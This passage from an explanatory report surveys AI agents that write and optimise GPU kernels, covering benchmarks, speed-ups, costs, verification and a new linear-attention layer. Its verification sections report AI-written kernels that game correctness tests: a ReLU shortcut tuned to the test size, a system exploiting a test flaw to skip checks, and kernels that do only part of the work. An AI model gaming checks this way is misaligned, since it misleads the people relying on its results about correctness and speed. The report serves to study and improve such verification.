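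Timing needs care too. In SOL-ExecBench, the test program fixes the chip's clock speed, runs the kernel ten times to warm up, and then times 50 runs. It clears the chip's cache before each timed run so the kernel can't reuse data from the previous run. It does all this three times and averages the results.

The agent next runs a profiler to see where the time went. PyTorch used five kernels for Meta's convolution. Two rearranged the input and the weights into the layout that NVIDIA's convolution code expects, one did the convolution, one changed the layout back, and one added a constant. The convolution itself took only about a quarter of the time, so a kernel that works on the original layout might be faster overall even if its arithmetic is slower. The agent's final version does this with two kernels, one to pack the weights and one for everything else.

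After each edit, the system tests and times the kernel and decides whether to keep the change. KernelEvolve stores every attempt in a tree, including the failures, so it can go back to an earlier version and try another branch. The first drafts took about 0.5 milliseconds, slower than PyTorch's 0.34. After 300 attempts, the best kernel took 0.15 milliseconds.

The agent's kernel is 2.3 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version. Engineers already knew a workaround, which treats the sequence as a flat image so that PyTorch can use NVIDIA's better-tuned image code. The workaround takes 0.24 milliseconds, and the agent's kernel is 1.6 times as fast as that. The second comparison is more relevant because a competent engineer would have used the workaround.

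Some systems also give the agent a roofline estimate, which is the least time the chip could need for a given problem. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), a language model works out the estimate for each problem. The system then uses it to steer the agent, allocate compute, and catch kernels that seem faster than the hardware allows.

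### Search, training and division of labour

Repeatedly editing a single kernel can easily get stuck, because reaching a better design may take several edits, and the first may make the kernel slower. To address this, evolutionary search maintains a population of working kernels, picks promising ones as parents, uses the language model to generate variants, and keeps the best. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) divides the population into "islands" with different instructions. One island's instructions might focus on fusing operations and another's on memory access. When progress stalls, the system may copy a good kernel from one island to another.

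Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, making the choices that led to fast kernels more likely. It suits kernel tasks well because a program can compute the reward from a kernel's correctness and speed. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trains a model this way on artificial problems of increasing difficulty, in sessions of up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) combines training with evolutionary search. It trains the model to make the kinds of steps that most improved kernels in past searches, rather than to write a whole kernel at once. A company could do this training before it found a new architecture, so the training needn't lengthen the rebuild.

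Several agents can also split the work. In KernelEvolve, one agent studies the profile and earlier attempts, and another looks up relevant documents. Meta's KernelAgent, which Liao and colleagues mention as earlier work, also uses several agents to turn PyTorch programs into verified Triton kernels.

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of such a system matter. The AVO system, from NVIDIA, gives one coding agent control of the whole evolutionary search, including which earlier kernels to study and when to run tests. A supervising process steps in when the agent stalls or repeats itself, for example by alternating between a fast kernel that gives wrong answers and a correct one that is slow. In one 24-hour test on an attention task, the full system produced a kernel that took 18.4 microseconds. Without the supervisor, the kernel took 34.6 microseconds. Without the library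 of manuals and example code, it took 18.8 microseconds, so the library made little difference in that test, although it mattered more in a second one.

### From KernelBench to SOL-ExecBench

The field's best-known test is KernelBench. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations to fuse, and 50 whole models. They score the results with

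fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speed-up exceeds p) / (all tasks)

The fast_p score is the percentage of tasks for which an agent writes a correct kernel that runs more than p times as fast as PyTorch. Suppose an agent attempts 250 tasks and writes 200 correct kernels, of which 120 beat PyTorch and 40 are more than twice as fast. Its fast_0 is 80%, its fast_1 is 48% and its fast_2 is 16%. In February 2025 the best models matched PyTorch in under 20% of cases, though results improved when a model could see errors and timings and try again.

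That figure is now out of date. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. Kernel-Smith claims the best average speed-up on the benchmark, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 running in the same evolutionary loop. CUDA Agent also claims record performance. It reported in February 2026 that earlier systems still couldn't compete with torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which is a tougher baseline than PyTorch running one operation at a time. In all these cases the developers measured their own systems.

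KernelBench has also become less informative. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that its whole-model tasks include old networks such as ResNet and BERT, and that an agent can beat plain PyTorch without using any of a new chip's special features. SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems for the B200, drawn from 124 more recent models, including some with Mamba and linear-attention layers. A fifth of the problems are backward passes. The scoring compares each kernel with the hardware limit as well as with other software.

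Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran its agents on all 235 problems for three weeks with 27 B200s (Lin, Modi and colleagues, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*). A planner agent assigned problems to worker agents and reassigned the workers based on results. A single text file held the rules, the output format and the tests. No developer stepped in during the run.

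The baseline was PyTorch code that an agent had already optimised. Cursor's agents beat it on 149 problems (63%) and more than doubled its speed on 45. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.38 times. Staff at Cursor and NVIDIA wrote up the results, and NVIDIA also built the benchmark, so this is not an independent test.

Two comparisons with hand-tuned code are more useful. The agents' attention kernel for processing prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was 1.84 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving models. For matrix multiplication, the agents' code reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. It was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS when one matrix had few rows, as happens when a model generates text for only a few users.

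One excellent kernel doesn't make much difference to a system that is already well tuned. When the Cursor team put the attention kernel into SGLang, the time to the first token improved by 3%. The kernel accounts for only 2 to 5% of prompt processing, so a speed-up of 1.84 should save at most about 2.3% of the time. The measured gain is slightly larger, perhaps because of noise or because the kernel did better on the sizes in that test.

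### Meta's production kernels

KernelEvolve matters more than most of these systems because Meta uses it in production. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, reports that the agent raised the inference throughput of the Andromeda advertising model by over 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. The baseline was strong, since the model already used torch.compile and the vendors' libraries. On Meta's own MTIA chips, the agent raised the training throughput of another advertising model by over 25%. Both figures are for whole models, which makes them better evidence than the speed-up of a single kernel, but only Meta has measured them.

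Liao and colleagues report individual speed-ups over PyTorch of between 1.25 and 17 times. The 17 comes from an MTIA chip, where PyTorch is a weaker baseline than on NVIDIA's hardware. Meta also tested 160 basic PyTorch operations on three kinds of chip, and all 480 kernels gave correct answers, but not all were fast. For simple addition, the best kernel after 50 steps ran at 0.70 times the speed of compiled PyTorch. The blog post claims that all 250 KernelBench kernels were faster than their PyTorch references, whereas Liao and colleagues claim only that they were correct.

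The kernels are also fast only at some input sizes. The convolution kernel is fast at the sizes Meta uses, but on one much larger input it ran at half the speed of the known workaround. Another kernel, which fuses two matrix multiplications, is 2 to 4 times as fast as compiled PyTorch for up to 64 input features, but its advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. Meta checks the input size and falls back to the standard code where the agent's kernel is slower. A team with a new architecture could do the same only once it knew its sizes. Until then, agents would have to retune the kernels whenever the researchers changed the model's dimensions, though agents are well suited to that work.

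Meta's best-known claim is that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. The figure for human experts, 2 to 8 weeks for each kernel on each chip, is an estimate rather than the result of a timed trial. Each of the agent's attempts takes up a chip for 8 to 12 minutes if the same machine writes and tests the kernel. At that rate, the 300 attempts at the convolution would take 40 to 60 hours if run one after another. Meta can finish sooner by testing candidates in parallel.

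Even two days would be roughly 6 to 30 times as fast as Meta's estimate for an engineer. For kernels like this one, that is a plausible range for s, the speed-up on the work that agents do in the formula for total rebuild time. The range excludes the time an engineer spends on the specification and any review before release.

### Seven days on attention

Attention on the B200 is a much harder test, because the teams behind FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's cuDNN library had each spent months on it. Chen and colleagues ran AVO on the task for seven days, using a general-purpose coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to CUDA manuals, the chip's specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4. The agent explored over 500 ideas and kept 40 versions.

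In the most valuable change that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent removed a check on whether the kernel needed to rescale its earlier output. The kernel needs to rescale when a new block raises the running maximum. Version 19 skipped rescaling when it was unnecessary, but the check made threads wait for one another at every block. Version 20 dropped the check for blocks that need no masking. For those blocks, the kernel always multiplies its earlier output by a scaling factor, which is 1 if the maximum hasn't changed. Throughput rose by 8.1% without a causal mask (the rule that each token may attend only to earlier ones) and by 1.6% with one.

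The agent later fine-tuned how the kernel's 16 groups of threads share registers, the chip's fastest storage. Each of the chip's processors has a fixed number of them. Version 32 gave 192 registers to each of the 8 groups that compute the softmax, 80 to each of the 4 that rescale the output, and 48 to each of the other 4, a total of 2,048. The profiler showed that the rescaling groups were running out and using slower memory. The agent changed the split to 184, 88 and 56, with the same total, and the kernel ran 2.1% faster without the mask.

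The final kernel was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 with the causal mask, which is how language models normally use attention, and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without the mask, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long sequences and not measurably faster than either cuDNN or FlashAttention-4 on shorter ones. The gains weren't limited to the sizes the agent tuned for. Across 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and mask, the kernel averaged 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 and was faster in 74 of them. The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant in which several attention heads share keys and values.

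This result is impressive, but the agent had the source code of the best open kernel and improved on it by a few per cent, so this was not a rebuild. People had spent months on that kernel, and much of that time went on finding the design. The test also covered only the forward pass, while training needs the backward pass too, which is harder.

Chen and colleagues' test on Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer in Qwen3-Next, more closely resembles work on a new architecture. After the agent had worked for seven days on a B300, a close relative of the B200, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the Flash Linear Attention library's, taking 0.435 milliseconds instead of 1.785. The gain is probably so large because far fewer people had tuned the library's kernel for this chip.

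| Kernel | Chip | Baseline | Speed-up | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 SOL-ExecBench problems | B200 | PyTorch optimised by an agent | 1.38 on average | Lin and colleagues, Cursor and NVIDIA |
| Matrix multiplication | B200 | cuBLAS | 0.86 | Lin and colleagues, Cursor and NVIDIA |
| Attention on prompts | B200 | FlashInfer | 1.84 | Lin and colleagues, Cursor and NVIDIA |
| Convolution, main size | H100 | Known PyTorch workaround | 1.62 | Liao and colleagues, Meta |
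| Attention, causal | B200 | cuDNN | 1.004 to 1.035 | Chen and colleagues, NVIDIA |
| Attention, causal | B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1.05 to 1.105 | Chen and colleagues, NVIDIA |
| Gated DeltaNet | B300 | Flash Linear Attention | Up to 4.1 | Chen and colleagues, NVIDIA |

The speed-up mostly depends on how much people had already tuned the baseline. This is mildly encouraging for a rebuild, since nobody has tuned the baseline for a new layer. But agents don't always match good human code. Chen and colleagues gave AVO about 11 hours per task on an H100. Its kernel for one kind of attention beat FlashInfer's reference on 60% of the inputs, but its kernel for processing prompts with latent attention, a variant that DeepSeek uses, beat the reference on only 10.5%.

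All of these results come from the systems' developers or their partners, and stricter tests by other people have sometimes lowered such figures. Most of the results are also for well-documented chips and operations with plenty of public code.

### What a fast kernel costs

Published figures on the resources these systems use are incomplete. *CudaForge* (2025) reports that an earlier system used about 6 H100-hours and $5 in language-model fees per kernel, and describes this as expensive. Cursor's run used up to about 13,600 GPU-hours (27 GPUs × 21 days × 24 hours), or 58 per problem. Neither Cursor nor NVIDIA gives a token count, and Liao and colleagues leave measuring token use to future work.

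Suppose a GPU-hour costs $5 and an engineer costs $5,000 a week. The chip time for one of Cursor's kernels would then cost about $290, while Meta's 2 to 8 weeks of expert work would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The language-model fees could well exceed the chip cost, since an agent may read and write a lot of text over several days. But the fees would have to be more than thirty times the chip cost before the agent cost as much as two weeks of an engineer's work.

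People still chose the problems, wrote the reference implementations and tests, and assembled the document libraries. This work is done before the timed part of a benchmark begins, but in a rebuild someone has to do it for each new operation. Much of it can be reused for the next one.

Optimists also expect a company in a hurry to run more agents. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that this helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. On one attention task, a single 24-hour run produced a kernel that took 18.4 microseconds. Eight 32-hour runs, which shared their best kernels every four hours, produced one that took 14.7 microseconds. The eight runs used over ten times as much machine time to make the kernel 1.26 times as fast. Extra agents are probably more useful for working on different kernels at once.

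### How close the kernels are to the hardware limit

AVO's attention kernel peaked at 1,668 trillion operations per second on the B200, about 74% of the roughly 2,250 trillion at which NVIDIA rates the chip for 16-bit numbers. FlashAttention-4 reports 71% for its own kernel. A kernel that reached the rated limit would be at most 1.35 times as fast as AVO's.

Most other kernels have much more room. SOL-ExecBench measures it with a "speed-of-light" score. Let T be the kernel's running time, B the baseline's time and L the least time that the roofline allows. Then

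score = 1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. Because the score also depends on the baseline, it doesn't measure the fraction of the roofline a kernel achieves. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a score of 0.56 means the kernel takes 89 microseconds and runs at 56% of the maximum speed. If the baseline takes 500 microseconds instead, the same score means the kernel takes 404 microseconds and runs at 12% of the maximum speed.

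The median score in Cursor's run was 0.56. Solving the formula for (T − L) / (B − L) gives 0.79, so on a typical problem the agents closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit. Among the best results, the attention kernel for Llama scored 0.97, closing almost the whole gap. A kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer with 4-bit numbers was 1.39 times as fast as its baseline but scored only 0.58, closing little more than a quarter of the gap. The Cursor team attributes the low median to a shortage of GPUs and expects better results with more GPUs.

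NVIDIA's own agents had a median score of 0.73 on the same problems, but their baseline was the original PyTorch references, which are much easier to beat. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA also found almost no relation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and how close it comes to the chip's speed limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still run at less than a tenth of the speed the chip allows.

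*SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates these limits, shows why. On average, PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the limit for KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times as long for its whole models. If an agent doubled PyTorch's speed on the whole models, they would still take about 27 times as long as the limit. Nobody could close the whole gap, because the limit assumes that the chip fuses all operations perfectly, and a real chip often can't keep enough data in its fast memory to do so.

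## Whether agent-written kernels hold up under stricter tests and real workloads

Developers report speed-ups only for kernels that passed a correctness test, but many of those kernels are wrong. The usual test uses only a few random inputs of one size. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) ran twelve stricter checks on 2,638 machine-written kernels that had passed such a test. About 40% were wrong regardless of the numerical tolerance chosen. This is one person's audit of one system's output, so the share could be quite different elsewhere, but other researchers have found the same kinds of fault.

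### How a wrong kernel passes

The simplest reason an incorrect kernel can pass is a loose tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that KernelBench's test, which allows an error of 0.01 in 16-bit arithmetic, accepts an output of all zeros on 4 of the 60 single-operation problems they tried at that precision. One of the four is a softmax whose 393,216 outputs sum to 1, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025 and zero is well within the allowed error.

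Two faulty kernels in the team's own experiments passed testing this way. One applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The team considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and recorded a 283-fold speed-up.

Predictable inputs are another weakness. KernelBench draws its test numbers from between 0 and 1, so none is negative. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes code that the model GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. If the input has exactly the size used in the test, the code returns it unchanged, which gave a speed-up of 374 times. For any other size it runs a proper kernel, so varying only the size in the test would not have exposed the shortcut.

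Other faults look like ordinary programming mistakes. In a normalisation kernel, GPT-5.5 calculated variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which needs only one pass through memory but can lose precision. For example, if the numbers are close to 1,000 and their variance is 0.01, the two quantities are about 1,000,000.01 and 1,000,000. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so the subtraction gives zero. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by three.

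Training can also expose errors that do not show up in a single run of a kernel. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and each training step should add 0.001 to it. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so a kernel that stores the weight only in that format rounds the sum back to 1.0. After one step the error is 0.001, which would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. After 1,000 steps the weight should be 2.0 but is still 1.0. Standard training code avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of each weight, but an agent trying to reduce memory traffic might well remove the copy. Real updates vary in size and sign, so the drift would usually be less obvious.

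### Why a search for speed finds wrong kernels

This can happen without any intent on the agent's part. A kernel that skips part of the work is faster than one that does all of it, so a search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will favour kernels that skip work the test doesn't check. If 1% of an agent's attempts are wrong but still pass, the chance of at least one such kernel in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and it will often be the fastest. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it rewards these kernels too. The two faulty softmax kernels appeared in ordinary sampling, without any training or search for speed.

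In the best-known case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its researchers later published a tougher benchmark, robust-kbench.

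In response, developers of the better systems now check for many known tricks, but those checks don't cover new ones. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut more than a year after Sakana's announcement.

### KernelBench with a stronger baseline

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford made two changes to KernelBench. They tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. They also strengthened the baseline, which is PyTorch running on 32-bit numbers without the tensor cores. They did this by switching on TF32, a mode that takes one line of code to enable and uses the tensor cores for 32-bit matrix multiplication. TF32 is slightly less precise but can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast.

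Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. When the tests used hidden inputs and the PyTorch baseline used TF32, the average fell to 0.88, and the six other models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. The TF32 baseline lowered results most on problems with a lot of matrix multiplication. On short sequences of operations, it cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs cut the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline cut it further to 0.90.

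These figures are for first drafts. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the problem once, had it write five kernels, and kept the fastest correct one. The models received no error messages or timings and could not revise their work. The attention and convolution kernels that beat expert code came from hundreds of rounds of revision, so a score of 0.88 is weak evidence of what an agent could achieve in a week.

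The new baseline also seems unfair to some kernels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises a model for handing matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which is often the sensible choice. In one of their examples, PyTorch takes about 0.95 milliseconds and GPT-5.5's kernel takes about 4.5 (0.21 times the speed). They attribute this to how little time the kernel saves by fusing the smaller steps, but a small saving can't explain an extra 3.6 milliseconds. More likely, the kernel's call to cuBLAS ran without TF32 while the baseline used it.

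Their test with bfloat16 avoids this problem, since PyTorch uses the tensor cores for that format by default. It is also closer to how people run large models. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on short sequences and 1.12 times on whole models, but only 0.90 times on single operations. It solved 84.5% of the short sequences correctly, compared with 99% in 32-bit arithmetic. The baseline was still plain PyTorch rather than torch.compile, which is harder to beat. So the best model can produce useful speed-ups without feedback, but they are far smaller and less reliable than the original scores suggested.

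Speed-up figures also leave out memory. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak GPU memory use. Fusion usually saves memory on single operations, where 82% of GPT-5.5's kernels used less than PyTorch, but only 36% did on whole models. Gemini 3 Flash's code for a small network, for example, stored a second, rearranged copy of every weight to avoid rearranging them later, although cuBLAS already handles that rearrangement with almost no overhead. The code needed 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of the speed. In a large model, extra memory use can mean smaller batches or more chips, which might cancel out a gain in speed.

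### Kernels on sizes the agent never saw

Zhang and colleagues made all four hidden inputs in their test the same size as the original input, because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it fast. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 fixed the number of channels at 64, so the compiler could lay out the whole loop in advance and keep every value in registers. That kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

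A kernel like this becomes a problem when it returns wrong numbers at a new size instead of stopping with an error. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' kernels fail at new sizes. The AMD team gave Claude Code, Cursor and Codex 196 tasks on one of the company's MI300X chips, with up to an hour for each task. The agents could compile, test and profile their code, and saw several input sizes while working. The team then tried each kernel on eight more configurations, including very large and very small inputs and awkward sizes such as 131.

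The clearest comparison covers 24 operations that appear in the benchmark twice. In one version, the agent has to speed up a working kernel written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Where the original kernel worked at sizes the agent had not seen, the agent's kernel did too in 93.6 to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In the other version, the agent writes the kernel from scratch, given only PyTorch code. Most agents got nearly all of these kernels right at the sizes they had seen, but only 59.7 to 90.3% stayed correct at unseen sizes. Agents also improved 148 existing Triton kernels, most of them from vLLM, and 90.9 to 99.4% of those stayed correct at unseen sizes.

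A new layer starts out like the second version, so agents will probably hard-code sizes in the first kernels they write. The results also suggest that a team could avoid this by first getting a plain kernel that works at every size, testing it thoroughly, and only then asking agents to make it faster. However, this kind of optimization gave the Triton kernels average speed-ups of only 1.01 to 1.31 times.

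### Kernels from a production system

Benchmarks usually give every operation equal weight, but a few operations take most of the time in a real serving system. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the test problems in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* from recordings of Alibaba's systems. The recordings covered which kernels ran, at what sizes and for how long, on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. From 1,303 of these recordings, they drew 30 operations at 440 sizes.

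For each operation, let S be the least time the hardware allows divided by the time the agent's kernel takes, and let w be the operation's share of GPU time in production. The overall score is

score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₃₀S₃₀

The main attention operation has a weight of 0.361, so raising its S from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.036 to the score. The same improvement in a common normalisation step, with a weight of 0.025, adds only 0.0025. An operation with no correct kernel scores zero.

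The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.107, so its kernels reached about a tenth of the hardware limit, weighted by use. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.059. On the median operation, however, Opus's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of Alibaba's production kernels, and GPT-5.5's at 0.85 times. A model can score low and still come close to production speed on this measure because the median gives a minor operation as much weight as attention, and because production kernels can also be far from the hardware limit. Opus did fairly well on operations limited by memory bandwidth, with a median S of 0.207, but very badly on those limited by arithmetic, which take up most of the GPU time, with a median of 0.009.

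The test was harder than most because the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language with few public examples, for an unnamed chip that NVIDIA doesn't make. Many agents avoided using FlyDSL. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct answers in 84.8% of cases, but its programs spent less than half their running time in FlyDSL code. They spent the rest in PyTorch functions and ready-made kernels from the chip's vendor. Using existing code is reasonable for attention, but nobody has a ready-made kernel for a new layer, so a program that passed the test this way would leave the team with the slow version it started with.

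Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a better scaffold, with profiling, repeated revision and a library of about 300 reference kernels and 244 documents. On three operations, both models' kernels went from slower than the production kernels to between 1.06 and 1.31 times as fast. The evidence is thin because it covers only one size per operation, with one timed run each. The attention test also used an awkward size at which the production kernel reached only 36% of the hardware limit. For linear attention, the agent adapted a FlyDSL kernel for the same calculation that was already in the library. Still, the gain fits the results from NVIDIA and Meta, whose agents did well when given time, feedback and good documents.

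### How much of a workload the kernels can speed up

Amdahl's law, which limits how much agents could shorten a rebuild, also limits how much one faster kernel can speed up a model. If an operation takes 20% of the running time and a new kernel does it three times as fast, the total running time falls to 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.867 of the original, so the model runs about 1.15 times as fast. Even if the new kernel took no time, the model would run only 1.25 times as fast.

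Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares for seven workloads on A100 chips. They classed matrix multiplication, convolution and attention as already optimal when NVIDIA's libraries or FlashAttention ran them. This left agents mainly normalisation, softmax, table lookups and operations that treat each number separately. They then estimated the total saving based on how often, and by how much, GPT-5.6 had beaten the best PyTorch baseline.

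| Workload | Already optimal | Open to agents | Projected saving in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter transformer, serving | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter transformer, serving | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| 14-billion-parameter transformer, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Image network, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | Not given |
| Recommendation model, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% |
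| Recommendation model, serving | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The last figure comes from a set of twelve recommendation kernels the team built for the purpose. GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on 5 of them (41.7%), with a median speed-up of 1.552. The projected saving is therefore 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552), which is 8.6%. The transformer rows appear to use the same success rate, although it comes from recommendation kernels. With the KernelBench results instead (22 verified wins in 56 problems and a median speed-up of 1.235), the savings for transformers would be 0.7 to 1.3%.

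The paper is a preprint by three people who list no affiliation, and it covers one type of chip and one batch size per workload. Its premise that agents can't improve attention or matrix multiplication is slightly too strong, because NVIDIA's AVO has beaten FlashAttention-4 by several per cent. Its general conclusion is still plausible, that agents have little left to gain on transformers because people have already tuned the parts that take the most time.

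Unlike transformers, a new architecture would start with a main operation that nobody had tuned. If a slow first version of the new layer took 60% of the running time and agents made that layer ten times as fast, the whole model would run 2.2 times as fast. As the kernels improved, the share of running time that agents could still cut would shrink, as it has for transformers.

### What better checks cost

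Testing on extra inputs is the easiest remedy. Zhang and colleagues' method adds three runs per kernel, which usually takes seconds, and needs no change to the existing test program. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the size of the error by the size of the correct output, so that an output of zeros has an error of exactly 100%, however small the right answers are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether the output follows known rules, such as each row of a softmax adding up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both of their faulty softmax kernels.

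Tests still miss faults that barely change the answer. In one KernelBench problem, the program multiplies a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions by a list of targets and then averages the results. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to rows instead of columns. With random inputs, the average of a billion numbers is almost the same either way, so the kernel passed all four of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

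Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had passed the tests and beaten PyTorch. Both models flagged six of the kernels, and people judged four of those to be cheats. The true number of bad kernels is probably higher. Another 42 were each flagged by only one model, and Zhang and colleagues say eight of these contain incorrect algebra whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. An audit like this costs little in model fees, but people have to review the kernels on which the models disagree.

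Companies can also build checks into the agent's loop. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents beat kernels from the FlashInfer library without anyone writing code by hand, but the agents needed explicit rules against cheating and people to redirect them when they got stuck. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) presents Proteus, a system that automates both writing and validating kernels for serving models. Specialised kernels are easier to test in one respect, since the tests have to cover only the sizes that one model uses, but a change to the model can require more testing.

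The people who build the tests make mistakes too. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors of their own over 19 experiments, two of which hid real speed-ups. In one case, the reference and the agent's version started from different random weights, so three correct convolutions looked badly wrong. They exposed four of the ten errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole test.

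Formal verification mathematically proves properties of a kernel for every allowed input, rather than testing it on sample inputs. The easier proofs show only that a kernel is safe, for example that it never reads outside its memory and that its threads never interfere with one another. *ProofWright*, a system that uses agents to do the verification, proved such properties for 74% of the kernels written for KernelBench's single operations, taking about three minutes per kernel. At that rate, verifying only the winning kernel would add about three minutes to a search, compared with 15 hours for verifying each of 300 attempts.

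A safe program can still give the wrong answer, for example by subtracting two numbers where it should add them, as Pasham (2026) points out in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*. ProofWright proved that a kernel computes the same function as its reference only for some operations that treat each number separately. TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security firm CertiK, went further, proving 83 of 149 kernels correct and exposing 38 bugs, according to Sutter (2026) in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*. Proofs are therefore becoming practical for simple kernels, but a team can't yet count on one for every kernel in a new model.

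### When nobody has tested the reference

All of these methods compare a kernel with a reference implementation that people already trust. Thousands of people have used PyTorch's version of attention, so someone would have found any serious bug long ago. A new layer's reference may be a few weeks old, and perhaps only its inventor has run it. If it contains a mistake, a kernel that matches it exactly will reproduce the mistake, and a proof of equivalence won't reveal it. The layer's promising small-scale result might even depend on the bug.

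Nobody knows the right error tolerance for a new layer either. Engineers know from experience which parts of a transformer need 32-bit arithmetic, but they have to work this out for a new design. Suppose the layer keeps a running state, and at each token it multiplies the old state by a number a and adds something new. If every step adds a rounding error e, the total error can grow to e / (1 − a), which is 10e when a = 0.9 and 1,000e when a = 0.999. If a rises from 0.9 to 0.999 during training, a test on the untrained layer will understate the possible error a hundredfold.

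Some checks don't depend on the existing reference. A team can compare a backward kernel's output with the slope of the forward calculation f, which at x is approximately (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h for a small h. A 64-bit version of the layer helps to separate rounding errors from real mistakes. Shrestha used one to check a backward kernel for the Gated DeltaNet family of layers on Blackwell chips, then trained five members of the family with the kernel. A team could also write a second reference from the mathematical description alone. Agents can do that cheaply, though two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake where the description is ambiguous.

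Slow drift over a training run is harder to rule out. The direct test is to train a small model twice, once with the new kernel and once with the slow reference, and compare the results. If the reference runs at a tenth of the speed, it needs ten days on the same chips to repeat one day of training with the new kernel. A team in a hurry would probably compare only the start of training and might miss drift that appears later.

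## How agents do on operations and chips with few examples to copy

Coding agents learned to write kernels from existing code, most of it for today's architectures and NVIDIA's chips. An agent that writes excellent attention kernels may largely be adapting code it has read, so its skill might not carry over to a new layer that nobody has programmed before.

How serious this objection is depends on the part of the job. Someone first has to find a different sequence of steps that gives the same result and suits the chip, and then write the code for it. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) divide the work this way in *EGG*, their agent system. It first settles the structure of the algorithm, which they think limits how fast the code can run, and then tunes the code for the hardware. For a convolution, it might start from direct loops and from a version that rearranges the data into one large matrix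 multiplication. Both are textbook methods, and a new layer has no textbook methods to start from.

### The gated delta rule

The calculation inside Gated DeltaNet, called the gated delta rule, shows how far apart the two jobs can be. The layer keeps a table of numbers, its state S, and updates the table at every token t:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

For each token, the layer computes a key k_t (a vector scaled to length 1), a value v_t (another vector), and two numbers between 0 and 1, α_t and β_t. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The product v_t k_tᵀ is the table of every entry of v_t multiplied by every entry of k_t.

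The state S works as a lookup table, and multiplying it by a key gives roughly the value stored under that key. The factor α_t shrinks every stored value a little. The bracket erases a fraction β_t of the value stored under k_t, and the last term adds the same fraction of the new value. If β_t is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. The layer multiplies S_t by a third vector, the query q_t, to get its output.

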